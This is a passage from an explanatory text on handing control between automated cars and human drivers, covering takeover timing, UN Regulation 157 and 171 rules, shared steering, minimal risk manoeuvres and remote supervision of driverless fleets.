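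A simulator study tested 57 people at 100 km/h to find a suitable buffer. Each person took back control nine times to avoid an obstacle ahead, in light or heavy traffic and while doing memory tasks of varying difficulty. The request to take over always came seven seconds before the car would have hit the obstacle. Everyone avoided it, but in heavier traffic they braked harder, had less time to spare and felt less safe. Harder memory tasks also left them less time to spare, but didn't significantly change how hard they braked or steered.

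Drivers with a buffer of five to six seconds did best, and most wanted a total budget longer than seven seconds. Liang and colleagues used these preferences to set the buffer at 6.35 seconds for drivers expected to take over within three seconds, and 5.30 seconds for slower ones. The total budget is the expected takeover time plus the buffer, so a driver expected to need two seconds would get 8.35 seconds, and one expected to need five would get 10.3. Oddly, the total drops just past the three-second cutoff, from 9.35 seconds for a driver expected to need 3.0 to 8.4 for one expected to need 3.1.

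The evidence for this buffer is weaker than it looks. Every request came seven seconds ahead, so each driver's buffer was seven seconds minus their takeover time. The drivers with the longest buffers had reacted fastest, and they may have done better because they were more skilled or had an easier situation. The experiment also can't show that the benefit stops growing at six seconds, since only a driver who responded in under a second could have had a longer buffer. Liang and colleagues cite another study that varied the margin from three to six seconds. All the takeovers succeeded, and people liked four seconds best.

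The adaptive rule predicted drivers' preferred time budgets with 13% less error than a fixed seven seconds. But the preferences came from the same experiment, and since most drivers wanted more than seven seconds, a fixed budget of eight or nine might also have predicted them better than seven. No participant drove with an adaptive budget.

Adapting to the driver still makes sense because takeover times vary so much, but the car can't always give drivers as much time as they need. Giving a driver 10.3 seconds at 100 km/h requires 286 metres of notice, and Liang and colleagues accept that their method is unsuitable for sudden events such as another car cutting in. When the driver is absorbed in an e-mail, the car may have to adapt its speed as well as its warning.

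### The timing rules in Regulation 157

The timing of a takeover request, which the United Nations (UN) calls a "transition demand", depends on its cause. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must ask early enough to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, the car must ask as soon as it detects the event. It must also ask immediately if it detects a failure that prevents it from meeting the UN regulation's requirements.

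| Time since the request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Keep driving, give a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and shut off entertainment on its built-in screens |
| By 4 seconds | Make the warning more urgent and include one the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Start a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |

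The car may slow down while it waits for the driver to take over. If it detects a severe failure, it may start the minimal risk manoeuvre at once, so the driver can't count on having ten seconds to respond.

These rules imply a long warning for a planned exit. A car that holds 120 km/h for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² covers 472 metres before it stops, so it has to issue the takeover request almost half a kilometre ahead. The regulation sets no such distance for roadworks, because the car may not detect them in time.

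The car must also check that the driver is able to respond. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the belt, the car must request a takeover. Otherwise, it must have detected at least two signs in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it hasn't, it must warn the driver, then request a takeover if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds.

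If a driver falls asleep just after showing the necessary signs, a car that uses all the time these limits allow will wait 30 seconds before the warning, another 15 before the request and at least 10 more before it starts to stop. At 130 km/h, it will have travelled about two kilometres by then. This is acceptable if the car can handle everything on that stretch of road, but otherwise it is a long time to go without a driver.

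Shutting off the built-in screens is a good rule, but it doesn't stop drivers from using their phones, and holding a device slows takeovers more than looking at a mounted screen.

The United Nations has continued to amend Regulation 157. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) describes a supplement that mainly concerns lane changes and what happens when the driver restarts the engine. The separate regulation for fully automated driving systems should take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Under a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), Regulation 157 would no longer cover lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulation.

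### What to tell the driver

An alarm signals that something needs the driver's attention, but not what or why. A continuous display can show how well the automation is working before the driver has to step in. Norman wanted a similar running commentary from the autopilot of the China Airlines 747.

In 2007, Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee used a driving simulator to test an adaptive cruise control display that continuously showed how closely the car was following the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap was closing. When the vehicle ahead braked too hard for the cruise control to match, drivers with the display braked sooner and more consistently than drivers without it, and avoided a collision. In heavy traffic, they were also more likely to switch the cruise control off before it reached its limits. Seppelt and Lee concluded that continuous information was a promising alternative to warning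 drivers only when the automation fails.

Tove Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested a display of the car's confidence more directly. They had 59 people supervise a simulated automated car in snow and showed some of them a continuous estimate of how well the car could drive itself. Those who saw it trusted the car less and took over faster when they had to, although they spent more time looking away from the road. This suggests a good display can help people decide when it is safe to look away. But both experiments compared a display with no display, so they don't show that continuous information works better than a well-timed alarm.

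More information doesn't always help. In the dot experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, people made no better use of the aid when it displayed the strength of its evidence. Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, describe a Tesla display that shows lane markings and surrounding vehicles in detail. They think it builds trust but distracts a Level 2 driver, who should be looking outside. The display also shows only what the car has detected, so the driver has to notice what is missing.

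A display can also be too subtle. In a Volvo S90 and a Mercedes E-Class that Carsten and Martens examined, a steering-wheel symbol changed from green to grey when the lane-keeping stopped working properly. A driver who was watching the road, as the system required, would notice this only by chance. Some cars sounded a warning when the automation dropped out, but only if the driver was not holding the wheel. These designs date from before 2018 and may not represent cars now on sale, but designers could easily repeat the mistake. People tend to assume that a system that is on is working, and that it will warn them if it isn't.

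Carsten and Martens also doubt that it helps to tell drivers which SAE level is active. Drivers want to know whether the car can hold its lane, change lanes or get round a roundabout, and they can't tell this from the level. Carsten and Martens would rather have the car prompt a quick, familiar response than make the driver reason about its software. Movement and vibration can help, because a driver can feel the car slow down without reading anything.

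In 2018 Lex Fridman, then a researcher at MIT, proposed as a general design principle that a system should communicate its limits. Under this principle, which he called "imperfect by design", designers assume the system will remain flawed and concentrate on showing the driver how it perceives its surroundings, especially where it falls short. This is good advice for a car that needs supervision, and it discourages carmakers from hiding weaknesses behind a smooth display. But it is not an experimental result, and it works only for limitations that the designer knows about or the car can detect.

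At Level 2, the most useful display is probably one the driver can read at a glance, backed by a sound or vibration when the car's abilities change. A Level 3 car can show more, since its driver doesn't have to watch the road. But when it asks the driver to take over, a detailed picture on the dashboard competes with the road for the driver's attention. For this request, Regulation 157 requires a simple image of hands and a steering wheel.

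### Passing control gradually

In an abrupt handover, the simplest form of traded control, the automation does all the steering until it switches off, and then the driver does all of it. In a gradual handover, both steer for a few seconds while the automation's share shrinks. This lets the driver feel how the car responds before controlling it alone.

Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi (2025), in *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover*, compared several ways to do this. They treated driver and machine as two players in a cooperative game, both turning the same steering wheel. Each player tries to keep the car close to a planned path without using too much effort. A number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight each player's aim of staying on the path gets:

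driver's weight = α × driver's maximum

machine's weight = (1 − α) × machine's maximum

The model then finds a Nash equilibrium, a pair of steering strategies that neither player could improve by changing only their own. In the abrupt switch, α jumps from 0 to 1. In other versions, it rises steadily or along a curve, or stays at one half throughout the transition. The adaptive version starts from an equal split and gives the driver less weight when the car strays from its path or points the wrong way:

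α = 1 − min(0.5 + k₁ × distance from path + k₂ × heading error, 1)

The errors are absolute values, and k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the machine responds to them. If the driver steers well, α stays at 0.5, but with bad enough steering it falls to zero and the machine takes over again.

To make the simulated drivers realistic, the researchers had ten people drive along a set path in a simulator and fitted a model to each person's steering. The simulated drivers then changed lanes at 120 km/h to avoid an obstacle, with the transition starting at three seconds and ending at eight. In a harder test, they also had to return to the original lane.

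The abrupt switch produced the largest errors in both tests. In the harder test, sharing control equally reduced the total error by 10.64% compared with the abrupt switch, and the adaptive version reduced it "further" by 14.44%. The adaptive version's error was therefore about 14% lower than the abrupt switch's if both figures use the switch as their baseline, or about 24% lower if the second is measured against equal sharing. For one driver model, the adaptive version also roughly halved the range of steering inputs.

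This is a reason to test gradual handovers on people, but not yet evidence that they are safer. The ten participants never experienced a handover, and a wheel that partly steers itself may confuse a real driver. The scoring also favours sharing, because it counts the driver's steering effort as part of the error, which falls whenever the machine does some of the steering. The adaptive version gives the driver at most half the weight during the transition and the rest all at once at the end, so at least half of the handover is still abrupt unless the designers add another stage.

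The larger problem is that Shehmar and colleagues assume the simulated machine can help the driver along the right path around the obstacle, but a car often hands back control because it can't work out the right path. At the roadworks, a machine following the old white lines would pull the wheel towards the cones while the driver tried to steer away. Gradual transfer suits a planned motorway exit, or a fault that leaves the steering reliable, better than a scene the car has misinterpreted.

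Under Regulation 157, the driver can always override the steering by turning the wheel with enough force. During a request to take over, the car may hand over control when the driver takes hold of the wheel, but it must first confirm that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. The car may not switch to a lower level of automation that keeps steering or controlling the speed, which could leave the driver unsure who is driving. It may keep giving corrective steering help that gradually fades, and it must leave emergency braking on.

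Checking the driver's eyes and hands is useful, but Volvo's experiment showed that a driver can pass both checks and still fail to act. The model by Sun and colleagues, which predicts dangerous takeovers, might show when a driver needs help for longer. Permanent shared control, in which the driver never stops steering, would avoid the handover.

### If nobody takes over

When the driver doesn't respond, the car must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. Under Regulation 157, it turns on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². It can brake harder briefly to rouse the driver, or if something serious has failed. The driver can still take over while the car is stopping.

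Where the car stops matters as much as how it stops. The United Nations lists the hard shoulder, an emergency lane, the side of the road, the slowest lane and the car's own lane as options, and requires the car to choose whichever reduces the risk most in the circumstances. A system designed for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, but a slower system may stop where it is, which is more reasonable in a traffic jam than on an open motorway.

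A stationary car in a live lane is dangerous because other drivers don't expect it. If a driver approaching at 120 km/h realises from 100 metres away that the car is stationary, takes 1.5 seconds to brake and then brakes at 8 m/s², they will hit it at about 63 km/h. Hazard lights give approaching drivers more warning, but in both fatal Ford crashes, neither the driver nor the automation responded to a stationary car. A minimal risk manoeuvre that ends in a live lane can therefore create a hazard that other partly automated cars handle badly.

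Changing lanes to reach the hard shoulder also creates risks. In an ordinary lane change, the regulation does not let the car force an approaching vehicle to brake harder than 3 m/s², but during a minimal risk manoeuvre the limit is 3.7 m/s². The car should also normally wait three seconds before starting to change lanes. In effect, the higher limit allows slightly more risk to people in the next lane so that the car can avoid stopping in traffic.

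The car's condition should affect how and where it stops. If the driver has fallen asleep but the car is working normally, it can slow gently and continue to a hard shoulder, since the regulation limits how hard it brakes but doesn't require it to stop in the shortest distance. If the sensors that watch the next lane have failed, the car may be unable to change lanes, so the fault that forces it to stop can also prevent it from reaching the safest place to do so. Roadworks can also block the hard shoulder.

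Stopping can still be the best choice, because a car that can no longer detect what is around it may hit somebody if it continues. But "minimal risk" means the least risk the car can achieve at that moment, which may still be high. The car must not move again until a person instructs it to, so a driver who has lost consciousness stays in the lane until someone helps.

### Failures that trigger no request

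Regulation 157 requires the car to recognise every situation in which it needs to hand over control, and its rules for unplanned events and failures start "upon detection". In a silent failure, such as following the old white lines into the cones, the car doesn't detect the problem. It therefore doesn't begin a handover, however well designed, and no unanswered request triggers a minimal risk manoeuvre.

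A confidence display doesn't solve the problem of silent failures, because the car calculates its confidence from the same faulty picture of the road. If it shows high confidence during a silent failure, it could be worse than no display, since it gives the driver a reason to keep reading instead of watching the road.

The supervision formula can be split to show how much this matters. If d is the share of dangerous machine errors that the car detects, then:

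crashes per mile = f × [d × m₁ + (1 − d) × m₂] + h

Here, m₁ is the share of detected errors that end in a crash, and m₂ is the share of undetected errors that do. Suppose the car makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and detects 90% of them, and 2% of the detected errors cause a crash. The driver is reading and catches none of the undetected errors, and h is zero. The car will crash about once every 85,000 miles. A perfect handover would prevent every crash that follows a detected error, but the car would still crash once every 100,000 miles. If the engineers instead left the handover alone and raised the detection rate to 99%, the car would crash about once every 336,000 miles.

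These figures are invented, but they show why a better handover can't make up for poor detection. Engineers can turn some silent failures into detected ones by comparing independent sensors, or by checking the lane markings detected by the camera against a map. When the sources conflict, the car can slow down and prompt the driver to help. This doesn't work if the sources all fail for the same reason, as the cruise control and emergency brake did in the Fords.

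Regulation 157 requires the automated system to check itself continuously, which can reveal a dead sensor or a loss of range. It is harder to detect when the system misreads a scene even though its sensors work. Under the regulation, a single malfunction of this kind "should not induce hazardous event", and carmakers must demonstrate how their design prevents such an event.

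## Should designers avoid relying on a handover?

A handover works only if the car detects a problem and the driver responds in time. Designers who don't want to depend on both can keep the driver watching throughout, let the driver and machine steer together, delay automation until it can manage without a driver, or remove the driver now and restrict where the car goes.

### Keep the driver watching

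A driver who is already watching the road doesn't have to wait for a takeover request, so they can also catch failures that the automation doesn't report. To try to keep drivers watching, carmakers use eye-tracking cameras, reminders when drivers look away, lockouts that switch the automation off after repeated inattention, and training.

The possible gain is large. In the supervision formula, m is the share of dangerous machine errors that the driver fails to correct. If drivers miss every error that occurs while they are looking away, then:

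m = a + (1 − a) × s

Here, a is the share of errors that occur while the driver is looking away, and s is the share that a watching driver fails to correct. Suppose a is 20%, s is 5%, and the machine alone would crash once every 10,000 miles. Then m is 24%, and the pair crashes about once every 42,000 miles. Monitoring that always kept the driver's eyes on the road would cut m to 5%, and the pair would crash once every 200,000 miles. That is almost five times better, but still worse than the lone driver in the earlier example, who crashed once every 500,000 miles.

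Eye tracking can't reduce s, because s covers drivers who look but don't act. Volvo's test-track experiment, in which drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at, suggests that s can be high.

UNECE, the United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules, makes driver monitoring a condition of approval in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets minimum requirements for partial automation. The car must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver seems disengaged, the car must give distinct warnings, and if the driver still doesn't respond, it must come to a complete stop. UNECE acknowledges that better systems tempt drivers to supervise less, and that monitoring detects only physical signs of disengagement and can't directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the road.

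The rules are moving towards more automation and less contact with the wheel. The 2024 text mentioned manoeuvres that the car starts by itself, but UNECE's World Forum later removed the references because nobody had yet proposed approving such manoeuvres (GlobalAutoRegs, 2025). In January 2026, a UNECE working party endorsed amendments that would allow them. The car could overtake without the driver's confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on it everywhere else (ETSC, *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, 2026). Norway's representative welcomed the draft's stricter driver monitoring but worried that the new freedoms would bring assisted driving too close to automated driving, GlobalAutoRegs reports. A further proposal from April 2026 would let cars travel at up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads without asking the driver to hold the wheel (GlobalAutoRegs,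 2026).

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, objects that looking ahead doesn't guarantee readiness to act. Volvo's results support this. Hands-off driving also adds a physical delay, because drivers must put their hands back on the wheel before they can steer. ETSC also says that the European Union has no central agency to monitor crashes involving these systems, which will make it hard to find out whether the looser rules do harm.

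Better cameras could check more than the direction of the driver's gaze. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues, 2023) compared where people's heads were pointing with the positions of vehicles and pedestrians the car had detected. Seven people acting as safety drivers completed 25 laps of a route in Sydney. The software classed attention as low on 10 laps and regular on 15, and attention tended to fall as people got used to the technology.

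This is a better test than checking whether the driver is facing forwards, since a driver can face forwards and miss a cyclist at the side. But the software sorted the laps into two groups by how much people had looked at, and the study had no independent measure of their attention, so it doesn't show that the "low" group would have reacted worse. More fundamentally, the method can check only whether the driver looked at objects the car detected, and in a silent failure the most important object may be one the car missed.

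Tired drivers need a different check. The World Forum has adopted a separate regulation for systems that detect signs of fatigue and warn the driver, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026). A warning may persuade a tired driver to take a break, but it doesn't make them alert.

Lockouts have an advantage over reminders because losing the automation for the rest of the trip stays just as annoying as the car improves, even though the lower risk of a crash gives the driver less reason to watch the road. However, a lockout can only penalize inattention that the camera detects, and the San Antonio driver passed his Ford's camera check with glances of a fraction of a second. A lockout also returns all the driving to someone who was just inattentive. That makes sense for a driver who was texting, but a drunk or sleepy driver would be safer if the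 car stopped. The US regulator has not yet said whether the lockout in Tesla's 2023 recall was enough.

In Volvo's experiment, half an hour of training didn't solve the problem of drivers who look but don't act. Drivers who had attended a class crashed almost as often as those who had only read a manual (27% against 31%), although the groups were too small to rule out a useful effect. Airline pilots do learn to supervise automation, but they train for much longer, practise regularly in simulators and have a colleague in the next seat. Regulation 171 requires carmakers to supply educational material, but UNECE concedes that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand it.

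### Share the steering

In haptic shared control, driver and machine steer at the same time, and the driver can feel the machine's steering by touch. A motor pushes the steering wheel towards the angle the machine has calculated, and it pushes harder the further the wheel is from that angle. The driver can relax and let the wheel turn, or stiffen their arms and overpower the motor, without switching anything off. Simple versions are already on sale as hands-on lane-keeping assistance.

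We can treat the motor and the driver's arms as two springs, with stiffness k and h, that pull the wheel towards different angles. Ignoring the forces from the tyres, the wheel settles at:

wheel angle = (k × machine's angle + h × driver's angle) / (k + h)

Suppose the machine follows the old white lines at the roadworks and steers 4° left, towards the cones, while the driver aims for 6° right. If the driver's arms are twice as stiff as the motor, the wheel settles at 2.7° right. If they are half as stiff, it settles at 0.7° left. A real driver would notice and pull harder, but the designer still has to choose how strong to make the motor, since a stronger one helps more when the driver is wrong but does more harm when the machine is wrong.

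De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) give the fullest account of the arguments in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, which grew out of a debate they had staged in lectures over ten years. Abbink defends haptic shared control, and de Winter defends traded control, in which either the driver or the machine does the task at any one time. Petermeijer looks for common ground.

Abbink thinks that traded control creates the problems researchers have complained about since Bainbridge. A supervisor has nothing to do until something goes wrong, while a driver who shares the steering already has their hands on the wheel and feels the machine's limits as they arise. His best evidence is the 2008 simulator study in which automation failed just before a bend. Drivers with shared control stayed in their lane, while those with ordinary automation left the road. Abbink would switch to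 traded control once a carmaker can accept responsibility for the automation's driving.

De Winter replies that the everyday benefits are small. In one simulator study on a narrow road, shared control reduced drivers' average distance from the lane centre from 8.7 cm to 7.4 cm. They also drove faster with it, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7 km/h, which increases the energy of a crash by about 15%. The researchers could prevent the speeding by weakening the forces above a set speed. De Winter also expects conflicts, for example when the machine starts to overtake and the driver wants to stay in the lane. When driver and machine agree, the forces may be too weak to feel, so the driver can't rely on them to tell whether the system is on.

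De Winter's strongest evidence concerns emergencies. In another simulator study, the automation swerved to avoid a pedestrian, either with the driver's steering wheel disconnected or by applying forces to the wheel. Drivers whose wheel still worked often stopped the car from swerving enough. From these results, he estimates the collisions in 1,000 emergencies if the automation swerves correctly in 99% of them and into oncoming traffic in 1%. He gets 10 collisions with the wheel disconnected, 55 with strong forces on the wheel and 228 with weak ones.

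De Winter adds that disconnecting the driver would cause fewer crashes even if the machine were right only 75% of the time. When the machine's steering forces are strong, this can be true only if drivers failed to prevent a collision in at least 86% of the cases where the machine steered wrongly. Forces that strong hardly count as shared control, because the driver can't overrule them.

Abbink wants to leave emergency systems out of the debate, since they act only at the last moment and nobody relies on them for ordinary driving. De Winter accuses him of excluding an awkward counterexample. Abbink is right that a system that takes over for a second doesn't make drivers complacent the way an hour of automated steering does. But de Winter's figures are a good reason not to let an emergency swerve depend on the driver's cooperation. A car could share the steering in ordinary driving and still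 brake or swerve by itself in an emergency, although designers would have to work out how to move a wheel that someone is gripping.

Few experiments compare the two kinds of control directly. In *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020), 11 people steered a simulated vehicle round a track at 36 km/h. Each run had ten obstacles, including two that the driver could not see and two that the automation could not detect. With "autopilot", the machine steered until the driver pressed a button. With "active safety", the driver steered until the machine took over to avoid a collision. The table shows how many obstacles the participants hit.

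| Who could detect the obstacle | Haptic shared control | Autopilot | Active safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 of 198 | 5 of 198 | 3 of 198 |
| Machine only | 3 of 66 | 4 of 66 | 19 of 66 |
| Driver only | 2 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 0 of 66 |
| Total | 6 of 330 (1.8%) | 10 of 330 (3.0%) | 22 of 330 (6.7%) |

Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that shared control gave the best overall performance, but the differences between the three totals could be due to chance. The clearest result is that active safety did badly when only the machine could detect the obstacle, because drivers often wouldn't let the wheel turn. When only the driver could see the obstacle, the equivalent of a silent failure, shared control did no better than autopilot. Drivers began steering around obstacles 0.86 metres earlier on average with shared control than with autopilot, but at the speed they were driving this is less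 than a tenth of a second.

Working as a pair also introduced errors. People driving alone never hit an obstacle they could see, but the pairs hit nine obstacles that both partners could detect. The machine missed one obstacle in five, too often for anyone to become complacent, so the experiment doesn't test Abbink's main claim that sharing the steering keeps people alert when failures are rare. Petermeijer thinks the claim is plausible but has little evidence behind it, and he warns that after long use drivers could stop paying attention while still holding the wheel.

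Petermeijer suggests the answer depends on how complex the surroundings are. On a simple, well-structured road, the machine steers better than a person and can alert the driver early when it needs help, so traded control should do better. In moderately complex surroundings, where the machine's limits are hard to predict, shared control should do better because the driver can correct errors as they happen. In a crowded city centre, manual driving may have to replace even shared control. The chart that illustrates this is hypothetical, and the range where traded control does better is expected to grow as the technology improves.

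This common ground supports hands-free partial automation less than it seems to. Petermeijer prefers traded control where the car also has safeguards, such as the ability to bring itself to safety. A motorway is a simple road, but a Level 2 car may lack that safeguard, since it can drive into a hazard it hasn't detected. Complexity can also change within a few hundred metres. Our motorway is simple until the roadworks, where a car that used traded control on the open road would have to bring the driver back into the steering, which is another handover.

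### Hold the automation back

Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, reject everything between human driving and full automation. Under their "cliff-edge" principle, designers should keep the driver in control until the machine can take over the whole task, and then move directly to full automation. Until then, the sensors and computers would inform and support the driver.

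Adaptive cruise control shows how this would work. Carmakers developed it partly because more than a quarter of collisions are rear-end crashes, which suggests that drivers are bad at judging how fast they are closing on the vehicle ahead. Young and Stanton would use the same sensors to show drivers the gap and closing speed, or to warn them, instead of controlling the car's speed. They would also consider a low-tech answer, such as redesigning the backs of vehicles to make closing speed easier to judge. They don't object to machines that handle a narrow task without supervision, such as stability control, or to safety systems that stay in the background until the driver needs them.

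The case for this approach is that a driver who never stops driving doesn't have to regain control or awareness. The approach also fits the finding, in a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, that automation does less harm when it only informs people. But drivers can ignore information, and they learn to when false alarms are frequent. They may also offset the safety benefit by taking more risks. Young and Stanton acknowledge this, citing a warning that it could happen with a system that improves drivers' vision.

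The principle is less widely shared than Young and Stanton suggest. They cite the debate by de Winter and colleagues among the works that support holding automation back. But in that debate, de Winter wants more traded control, Abbink wants driver and machine to steer together, and the common ground includes both approaches. None of these positions fits the claim that anything between human and automated control "only causes problems".

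A bigger difficulty is that Young and Stanton want to hold automation back until it can take over with "perfect reliability". No car will ever meet that standard if it is taken literally, because every machine fails sometimes and nobody can define perfect driving. The dishwashers they praise for working without supervision don't meet it either. We leave dishwashers alone because a failure does little harm and nobody has to step in within seconds.

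Their reasoning supports a weaker condition, which is that the machine must not need a person to rescue it. The human problems they describe come from that need, so they disappear without it, even if the machine still crashes occasionally or works only in some places. For example, a robotaxi that stays within one city and can always stop by itself has no supervising driver to become complacent. A better version of the principle would be to remove the driver's duty to rescue the car wherever the machine alone is safe enough, and to keep the driver in control everywhere else.

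Young and Stanton address the objection that waiting would lead to more deaths. They accept that, according to some models, automated cars only slightly safer than people could save hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades. But they reply that such models may leave out the harm done by inattentive supervisors, and that supporting the driver can improve safety in the meantime.

The reply works well against partial automation. Holding a system back leads to more deaths only if the system would save more lives than the alternative, and crash records don't show that partial automation adds anything to emergency braking, which the principle allows. Supporting drivers also raises the standard that automation has to beat. Suppose today's drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country, and better warnings and emergency braking would cut this to 800. A driverless fleet that was 10% safer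 than today's drivers would kill 900, so switching to it would be a mistake.

The reply fails if a driverless fleet is imperfect but much safer than human drivers. If the fleet killed 500 people a year and human drivers with the best support killed 800, waiting for perfection would mean 300 more deaths a year. Young and Stanton expect full automation of driving to take several decades. That may be right for a car that can go anywhere, but robotaxis have already driven tens of millions of miles without a driver in a few cities.

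### Remove the driver

A driverless service limits where and when its cars drive instead of relying on a handover. The company can keep its cars off roads they handle badly and suspend trips in bad weather. If a car still meets something it can't deal with, it stops safely and contacts remote staff.

Nobody in the car can rescue it from its own errors, so m is 1 and the supervision formula becomes:

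crashes per mile = f + r

Here, f is the rate at which the machine would crash on its own, and r is the rate at which remote staff cause crashes. Removing the driver therefore makes sense only once f is low. Waymo's record suggests that f can be low, at least compared with the average driver's crash rate in some cities. The main objection is that this solution works only within the service area, so it doesn't help someone who wants to drive their own car from a village to the coast.

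People still have a role in these services, and how much it matters for safety depends on whether they advise the car or drive it. In SAE International's roadworks example, the remote human advises, because the vehicle drives the new path itself. If a pedestrian steps into the path, the car should brake without waiting for the adviser. The adviser can take half a minute to study the scene, because the car is standing still. But the adviser can still make a serious mistake, such as approving a path into a closed road, so r doesn't fall to zero.

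A remote driver steers and brakes through a data link and has to react to pedestrians seen on a screen. If pictures and commands take a total of 0.2 seconds to travel back and forth, the delay adds 2.8 metres to the distance a car at 50 km/h covers before it starts braking. If the connection fails, the car has no driver. Remote driving also still involves a handover, and a harder one, because someone who takes control of a moving car from an office starts with no awareness of the situation.

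Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, studied how to make remote driving workable for one dangerous manoeuvre, merging onto a motorway. In their mathematical model, a remote supervisor takes control of the merging car before a collision becomes possible. The system works out how far each vehicle could travel within t seconds if it accelerated as hard as it could:

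greatest distance = v × t + ½ × A × t²

Here, v is the vehicle's speed and A is its maximum acceleration. If both the merging car and a human-driven car on the motorway could reach the merge point within that time, the supervisor takes over. Hickert and colleagues set t at 5 to 8 seconds, based on how long people needed to take control safely in an earlier study.

Allowing the supervisor more time means calling on them more often. Suppose the merging car is 200 metres from the merge point at 20 m/s, the other car is 300 metres away at 30 m/s, and both can accelerate at 2 m/s². Within eight seconds they could cover 224 and 304 metres, so both could reach the merge point and the supervisor takes over. Within five seconds the merging car could cover only 125 metres, so the system would wait.

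The method can catch some errors that an ordinary takeover request would miss, because it depends on where the vehicles could go and not on whether the car detects that its own plan is bad. It can't help if the car fails to detect the other vehicle.

Hickert and colleagues also found that cooperation between automated cars could cut the need for supervision by orders of magnitude. When cars share their planned movements, many possible collisions are ruled out, and when they also make room for each other, more are. The number of supervisors needed per car therefore falls as automated cars become more common. But this is a theoretical result for single-lane roads, and it assumes, without testing, that supervisors drive as well as capable, attentive people.

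Staffing matters for advisers too. If a company runs 1,000 cars and each needs help 1% of the time, an average of 10 cars will need help at once. If requests arise independently, 10 staff would be too few about 42% of the time, and 20 would be too few about 0.2% of the time. But requests aren't always independent. If a power cut knocks out the traffic lights and a tenth of the fleet asks for help, 20 people will have to help 100 cars. Cars that need only advice can wait, though they may block the street. If the cars were moving and needed a remote driver, the shortage would cause crashes. To judge how driverless a service is, an outsider would have to know how often its cars ask for help, how long they wait, and whether the staff ever steer.

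### What each design takes for granted

The four designs rely on different strengths in the machine and the person, and they leave different amounts of time to correct an error.

| Design | What the machine must do | What the person must do | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the driver watching | Make only errors that a watching driver can notice and correct | Stay attentive with little to do, and act without a request | Often one to three seconds |
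| Share the steering | Steer well enough to help, but gently enough for the driver to overrule it | Keep steering and notice when the forces are wrong | Also short, but the driver's hands are already on the wheel |
| Hold the automation back | Give accurate information with few false alarms | Drive well and use the information | The same as in ordinary driving |
| Remove the driver | Handle every urgent event within its limits, or stop safely | Give sound advice from a distance | As long as the car can safely wait |

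A carmaker can combine these designs. A private car might one day drive itself along the motorway while its owner sleeps, then share the steering through town. The car would still need to hand over at the exit, but it could wake the owner ten minutes early and stop somewhere safe if they didn't respond. The handovers to avoid are those that end in a crash if the driver is a few seconds late.
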